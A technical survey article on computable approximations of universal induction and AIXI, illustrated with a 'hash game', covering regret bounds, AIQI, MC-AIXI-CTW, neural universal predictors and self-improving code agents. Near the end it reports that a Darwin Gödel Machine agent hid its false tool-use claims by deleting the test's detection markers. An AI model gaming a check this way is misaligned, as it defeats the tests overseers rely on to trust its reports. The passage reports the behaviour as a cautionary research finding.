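A learner can avoid excessive caution by competing with the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a model $M$ gives a set of distributions over outcomes for each action. The model is true if the environment always chooses a distribution from the set, though it may choose a different one each round. Regret over $T$ rounds is

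$$R_T=T\cdot\max_a\min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb E_P[r]-\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr]$$

A learner with low regret for every true model must earn nearly as much as the highest reward that any true model guarantees. In the hash game, the model "the payment equals the button" is true and guarantees 1 per round. Another model might have the payment reversed whenever $h$ is not a hash. This model is also true, since every string in the game is a hash, but it guarantees less. The learner must still earn close to 1 per round on average, so it must press 1 in almost all rounds.

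Appel and Kosoy give an algorithm that uses a prediction market to estimate what each action will produce, and chooses actions that either seem likely to yield a good reward or help distinguish between the models. The algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ in two settings but is not computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the same growth rate in a narrower setting. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

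| Setting | Regret | Main assumptions | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints, finitely many actions and outcomes (Appel and Kosoy) | $Z\sqrt{WT}$, times a factor for the geometry of the constraints | The true model is one of a known family with $Z$ dimensions; the constraints have $W$ dimensions | Not efficient |
| $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions (Appel and Kosoy) | $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$ | In at least one permitted behaviour of the environment, the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1 | Not efficient |
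| Linear constraints on average outcomes (Kosoy and Pathak) | $\sqrt T$, times a polynomial in the dimensions and other parameters | Actions and outcomes are points in balls; the constraints stay clear of merely touching the outcome ball | Polynomial time |

A simpler version of the algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible for each action, and plays the action whose worst case over its region is best. After repeating the action for a block of rounds, it averages the outcomes and expands the region if the average lies outside it. It never has to learn about possibilities that don't arise in the environment. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$.

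The hash game fits this form. An action $x$ between −1 and 1 means pressing 1 with probability $(1+x)/2$. The outcome has one coordinate for the payment, equal to 1/2 for a dollar and −1/2 for nothing, and 768 small coordinates for the bits of the two strings. The payment rule is then a single linear constraint requiring the payment coordinate to average $x/2$. This constraint doesn't restrict the strings, so the efficient learner can approach the full reward without checking a hash. With 769 dimensions, however, the bound may be useful only after very many rounds.

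This learner is far from universal because it considers only linear constraints. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their setting are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can handle them unless P equals NP.

### Correcting a model or discarding data

An agent could also keep using ordinary programs but accept ones that are sometimes wrong. *Limited agents need approximate induction* (Manfred, 2015) describes a bounded version of Solomonoff induction that receives 50 years of stock prices and runs out of time before finding any useful program that reproduces them exactly. Practical forecasters instead smooth the data and use imperfect models.

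One can turn an imperfect model into a program that fits exactly by listing its errors. Suppose a model gets a fraction $P$ of $N$ bits wrong. Manfred divides the bits into blocks of length $L$ and lists the positions of the errors in each block, which takes at most about

$$\frac NL\log_2(PL)+NP\log_2L$$

additional bits. For a million bits, an error rate of 1% and blocks of 1,000 bits, this is about 103,000 bits. Solomonoff induction therefore prefers the corrected model to a copy of the data as long as the model itself is shorter than about 897,000 bits.

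Listing another error in the next bit would take about $\log_2L$ more bits, which is about 10 here. The corrected model therefore gives odds of about 1,000 to one in favour of its prediction, although its past accuracy justifies only 99 to one. Manfred asks whether a better choice of $L$ would make the odds match the model's accuracy. A code based on a biased coin would give the right odds and need only about 81,000 bits for the corrections.

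Corrections do not help with the hash strings. A fast model gets about half of their bits wrong, and listing that many errors takes more space than copying the strings.

Manfred also suggests predicting a processed version of the observations, such as a smoothed curve or a denoised signal. In the hash game, the designer could delete the strings and give AIXItl only the buttons and payments. Candidates would then have no strings in the history to verify, so AIXItl's confidence could grow as AIXI's does.

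It is hard to know which parts of the observations to delete. If button 1 paid only when the first bit of $h_n$ was 1, and button 0 paid otherwise, an agent that deleted the strings would earn half the available money, while one that kept only that bit could earn all of it. In a comment on the post, jacob_cannell argued that predicting all observations wastes computation on features that matter little to the task, and recommended supervised learning, which concentrates on the relevant ones. This works when someone has already specified what to predict.

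The agent can't decide which data to keep by predictive accuracy alone, because a filter that deletes everything leaves a sequence that is perfectly predictable but useless. The amount of information discarded isn't a reliable guide either. In Manfred's example, a small change in starting conditions can greatly change a hurricane's route. Manfred leaves open how an agent should choose its models.

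### Predicting returns instead of observations

A model-free agent predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modelling the environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), the first such agent proven to behave near-optimally in general environments.

AIQI predicts its return, a weighted sum of the next $H$ rewards:

$$(1-\gamma)\bigl(r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{t+H-1}\bigr)$$

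The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. AIQI rounds the return down to a multiple of $1/M$ so there are finitely many values to predict. Its hypotheses are return predictors, which take the history and a proposed action as inputs and give a probability for each possible return. Bayes' rule raises or lowers their weights according to how well they predict returns. Observations are only inputs, as in the version of Solomonoff induction with the finite error sum.

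In each cycle, AIQI picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return. Because the return of a cycle is known only after $H$ rewards, AIQI uses $N$ mixtures in rotation, with $N$ at least $H$. Each mixture predicts the return in every $N$th cycle, so the returns of its earlier cycles are already known when it makes its next prediction.

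Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of the optimum. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can meet a tolerance of 0.1 by exploring in one cycle out of 1,000, looking 66 cycles ahead, rounding returns to thousandths and using 104 mixtures.

If AIQI looks only one reward ahead in the hash game, the best predictor forecasts a reward after button 1 and none after button 0. Adding the code for SHA-512 would make this predictor longer but no more accurate. AIQI's confidence in button 1 therefore grows as AIXI's does, even if no predictor can determine whether $h_n$ is a hash.

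With a longer horizon, the return also depends on AIQI's own later choices. The theorem therefore requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the true probabilities of returns under AIQI's own policy. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, so their theorem doesn't provide an agent that could run on a real machine.

AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching another player. In the earlier game, the right button leads to a second choice between 10 and nothing. If AIQI learns from a player who always makes the wrong second choice, it expects no reward from pressing the right button. AIXI could use its model of the environment to plan a better second choice, if it had some evidence about the option that player never chose.

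Kim and Lee use the same proof technique to show that Self-AIXI with random exploration is near-optimal. Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI was reasonable off-policy. Kim and Lee don't need that assumption, but Self-AIXI's hypotheses must still include the true environment and its own policy.

AIQI's approach also suggests a way to handle the betting game in which action 1 pays only if an earlier string is the hash of a later one. The time-bounded agent undervalued action 1 because it had to predict the later string first. AIQI predicts the payment right after choosing an action, so a simple predictor can learn that action 1 pays 90% of the time.

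However, the theorem would not cover a time-bounded AIQI in this game. The exact probability that action 1 yields a reward depends on how many inputs hash to the earlier string. It is 0 if there are none, 0.9 if there is one, and about 0.95 if there are two. A fast predictor cannot count these inputs, so a mixture of fast predictors lacks the grain of truth that the theorem requires, even if its estimate of 0.9 is the best that any of them can make.

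## What practical approximations do with unpredictable data

Programs that approximate AIXI on real machines do not use proofs. Some use a mixture small enough for a computer to evaluate exactly, and others train a neural network on the output of random programs. Both kinds can learn which button gives a reward, even though they cannot recognise an unverified hash. However, they are not guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, and they can make large errors in situations that were rare in training.

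### MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXI learns by weighing programs, and it plans by searching all possible futures. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both parts with fast algorithms to build the first practical approximation of AIXI, which they called MC-AIXI. The version described here predicts using context tree weighting (CTW).

The hypotheses are suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree looks at the last bit, then perhaps the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf stores how many zeros and ones have followed that context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

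$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being a 1, so a new leaf starts at one half.

CTW averages the predictions of all suffix trees up to a depth $D$, giving simpler trees more weight. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less and more than $10^{11}$ of depth 6 or less, but they share branches, so CTW can update the whole average in about $D$ steps per bit. Each node takes an equal-weight average of two probabilities for the bits seen in its context, one from its own counts and one from its two branches. This gives the exact average over all the trees, so the agent needs no proof that a prediction is valid.

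To plan, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture. It tries promising or little-tested actions more often and averages the resulting rewards. In most experiments it ran 500 simulations per decision while learning, and sometimes acted at random to explore. The time per cycle does not grow with the length of the history.

### Test games and scores

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games whose rules it had to learn from experience. The table lists the experience and search time the agent needed to play nearly as well as possible, along with its average reward. The last column gives the reward with a simpler planner that compares only the options for the next action and then simulates random play.

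| Game | Cycles of experience | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle | Reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
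| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger games, a tiger waits behind one door and a pot of gold behind another, and listening gives an unreliable clue. In the extended version, the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner does so badly there because random play after the first action rarely completes that sequence.

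The agent matched or beat two other learning algorithms on all eight games. In a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

These games suit suffix trees because recent events largely determine what happens next. Veness and colleagues say that the agent would perform poorly in environments that no tree of limited depth predicts well, and could not realistically handle real images or sound.

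### The hash game with suffix trees

After each press in the hash game, MC-AIXI-CTW would receive 769 bits: one for the payment, 256 for the preimage and 512 for the next hash. It has a separate mixture of trees for each bit. The trees find no pattern in the strings, so they give each bit a probability close to one half. Over 1,000 rounds, their total log loss exceeds that of a fair-coin prediction by at most about seven bits per position, less than 1% of the data.

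If the payment is the first of the 769 bits, the button is the most recent bit in its context, so a tree that branches once can predict the payment. After ten presses of each button, this tree outweighs the tree with no branches by about 46,000 to one. It then gives button 1 a 10.5/11 probability of paying, or about 95%, which rises to 99.95% after 1,000 presses. Only the payments affect the weights of these trees, much as an incomplete model can cover the payments alone. The agent learns to press 1 whether or not the current string is a hash.

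The result changes if the observation comes before the reward, which is the order Veness and colleagues use in their notation. The 768 bits of the strings then separate the payment from the button. The agent's context grows by one bit for each earlier bit of the percept, so at a depth setting of 96, the payment trees can use the previous 864 bits. This includes the button, which is 769 bits back. But a suffix tree can reach the button only by branching on all 768 bits in between, and practically no combination of these occurs twice, so every round leads to a new leaf, which predicts one half.

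Shorter trees learn only how often the agent gets paid overall. The agent therefore sees no difference between the buttons and earns about half the available money. The same order does less harm in tic-tac-toe because the same board positions keep coming back.

Veness and colleagues suggest an extension that would solve this problem. The trees could branch on any chosen set of yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on the most recent bits. If one question were whether the last press was button 1, a single branch would again be enough. The designer would have to include that question, just as someone would have to decide what matters under Manfred's proposal to preprocess the observations.

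The random strings also make it harder to plan ahead. Almost every simulated percept is new, so the search never revisits a simulated future and cannot compare actions beyond the first. The hash game doesn't require such comparisons, but a game that combined these strings with the extended tiger problem would.

### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach keeps the broad range of hypotheses but trains a neural network to imitate the mixture's predictions. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated training data by running random bits as programs on a universal machine, with limits on each program's length, running time and output. The network then learned to predict the output one symbol at a time.

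Training on samples works because the universal prior is much easier to sample from than to evaluate. At each step, the network's penalty is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the actual symbol. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is the mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often they occur in the data. Training therefore moves the network toward a time-bounded universal mixture without anyone having to compute that mixture.

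Most random programs produce dull output. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that choosing program symbols with unequal probabilities gave 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the resulting prior is still universal under mild conditions, one of which is that every program has a positive probability.

They trained several architectures in different sizes, including Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. One test used data from random suffix trees up to 24 bits deep, for which CTW is the optimal predictor. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer and LSTM matched CTW. LSTMs also handled sequences of 1,024 symbols. Larger networks generally did better. Large Transformers trained on random programs transferred what they learned to other tasks.

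Later work on ordinary data found weaker transfer. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to compress text, images and audio, using 165 gigabytes of raw data for each training set. The models did well on the kinds of data they were trained on, but generally transferred poorly to other kinds.

### How far training approximates Bayesian prediction

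*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach and applies the same reasoning to large language models. A network that predicts many kinds of sequences with fixed weights must infer from the context which kind it has been given. If it predicts as well as possible, its output equals that of a Bayesian mixture over the training tasks. Reaching that optimum requires a network that can represent the mixture and a training method that finds the right weights.

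Real models meet these conditions only approximately. One test of Bayesian behaviour checks how a predictor's probabilities change with new data. Suppose a predictor watching tosses of an unknown coin gives heads a probability of 60%. The next toss may raise or lower this probability, but the average of the two possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 60%. Genewein and colleagues report that leading language models systematically violate this condition. They attribute the violations to the gap between the theoretical optimum and a finite trained model.

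*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good predictions alone do not show that a model weighs programs by length, because a model can also predict well by exploiting statistical regularities. Sterkenburg also criticizes treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning.

The hash game illustrates the difference. If hashes look random to a fast network, it can never encode the strings as briefly as Solomonoff induction does, no matter how long it trains. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents an efficient method of Solomonoff-style prediction, but the method relies on the same assumption as Hirahara and Nanashima's, which rules out one-way functions.

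### Small average errors and rare environments

A trained network that comes close to the ideal mixture on average can still do badly in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how badly. They measure the training error $\eta$ as the number of extra bits the network needs, on average, to encode a whole sequence from the training distribution, compared with the ideal mixture. Let $S$ be the network's expected squared error in environment $\mu$, summed over all predictions. With their constant rounded, the bound is

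$$S\le 1.1\,\bigl(K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\bigr)$$

The first term is like Solomonoff's bound, and the second is the error added by approximation. The table shows both for a training error of one thousandth of a bit.

| Length of the environment's shortest program | First term | Cost of approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 11 | 1.1 |
| 20 bits | 22 | 1,150 |
| 30 bits | 33 | 1.2 million |

Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many environments. Suppose an environment always begins with a string that has probability one in a million under the mixture. Suppose also that a predictor matches the ideal one, except that it replaces the 1,000 predictions after that string with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only one sequence in a million begins with the string, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001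 bits. In this environment the string always appears, so the coin tosses add 500 to the total squared error.

The extra error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is at most $\eta\ln2$, or about 0.0007 in this example. A predictor can therefore do very well on average and still fail in an environment with low prior weight.

As a remedy, Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks then makes up 1% of the data and $\eta$ is still 0.001, the average error on that family exceeds that of an ideal predictor for it by at most about 5.8. This bound does not depend on how rare the family was before. Designers can also measure the training error separately for each category of task and minimise the largest one.

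Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that no single computable predictor can keep $\eta$ bounded as sequences get longer. A bounded $\eta$ would imply a finite total error on every computable sequence, but the predictor's total error on its own diagonal sequence is infinite.

### Whether hashes count as rare cases

Random programs would almost never produce the hash game as training data. If the game's program is 5,000 bits long, its share of the training distribution is about $2^{-5000}$. A fast network needs 512 more bits per round than the ideal mixture, or 512 million more over a million rounds. Weighted by the game's share, this adds less than $10^{-1490}$ bits to $\eta$. A network could therefore have a very low training error without ever predicting a preimage, and Li and Teng's bound gives no useful guarantee for this game.

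Predicting the payment is easier. Suppose the training data contain many games in which button 1 pays and all the strings are coin tosses. If SHA-512 is a good pseudorandom generator, the network's payment forecasts cannot differ, on average, between unverified hashes and coin tosses, because that difference could be used to tell them apart quickly. To the network, an unverified hash therefore looks like the random strings in its training data, so it is not a rare case.

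Completed rounds can still be unusual, because the training data would contain no hash followed by its preimage. A network that had somehow learned to compute SHA-512 could detect the match and change its forecast, but one that cannot compute the function would continue as before.

### Actions that training rarely tried

An agent that plans with a trained model also chooses the situations in which it uses the model. Suwandi extends Li and Teng's analysis to such agents. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the agent's behaviour makes any situation more frequent than it was in the training data. For example, if the training data include an action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, $\kappa$ is 100. The bound becomes

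$$S\le 1.4\,\bigl(K(\mu)+\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\bigr)$$

For a 20-bit environment and a training error of 0.001 bits, this is about 1,500 if the agent behaves as in training and about 145,000 if $\kappa$ is 100. Suwandi proves that infinitely many environments reach this order of error. But the two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. If every environment would produce the same observations up to the time of each prediction, only $\kappa$ matters. The environment's rarity adds to the penalty once the observations begin to identify that environment.

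Planning makes rarely tried actions more dangerous because it selects the action with the highest predicted reward. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses a sequence of 20 left or right presses. Every sequence earns a reward of 1 with probability one half, except 20 lefts, which earns it with probability one quarter. The model is correct about all the other sequences but gives 20 lefts a probability of three quarters, so the agent chooses the worst sequence.

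Random presses during training produce this sequence about once in a million attempts, so the mistake adds less than one millionth of a bit to the training error. An agent that chose at random would almost never be affected, but the planner compares all 1,048,576 sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which is the only one the model gets wrong.

A model can also be too pessimistic about an action. In another example, the training data contain only a safe action that gives a reward half the time. The model predicts this rate perfectly, so its training error is zero. But it also predicts that an untried action will be rewarded 10% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, so the planner keeps choosing the safe action.

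Suwandi's analysis keeps the model fixed while the agent acts, but MC-AIXI-CTW continues to update its counts, so it would gradually stop choosing 20 lefts after disappointing results. It would correct the pessimistic prediction only if it explored.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi also bounds how far the trained model's predicted value for a plan can be from the ideal mixture's. Suppose the plan has a 1% chance of reaching a situation that is more than 100 times as common under the plan as in training. With a training error of 0.001 bits, the two values differ by at most about 0.2. Reducing the training error further cannot remove the 1% chance's contribution to this bound, because the training data may not cover those situations.

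### From proof to testing in self-improving programs

Designs for self-rewriting programs have similarly moved away from proofs. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, contains its own code, a set of axioms about itself and its environment, and a program that searches for proofs. It rewrites part of its code only after proving that doing so now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. Like AIXItl, it cannot use a good program whose benefits it cannot prove.

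The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes instead. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that controls how the model uses tools and carries out tasks. An agent from a growing archive proposes a change to its own code and writes a new version, which attempts a set of programming problems. Versions that can still edit code join the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a later improvement may build on them.

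The language model stayed fixed, so all improvement came from the surrounding code. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and ways to compare several attempted solutions, and none required a proof that it would help.

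Testing has a similar weakness to planning with an imperfect model, because selecting for a high score can also select for mistakes in the test. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect these false claims.

In the hash game, testing would quickly find a program that always presses 1, but it wouldn't prove that any string is a hash. If that program earned a dollar in each of 1,000 randomly chosen rounds, one could be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 0.3% of such rounds. But a program that switched to button 0 in round 1,000,000 would also pass a test of the first 1,000 rounds. Only inspecting its code or running a much longer test would reveal the switch.
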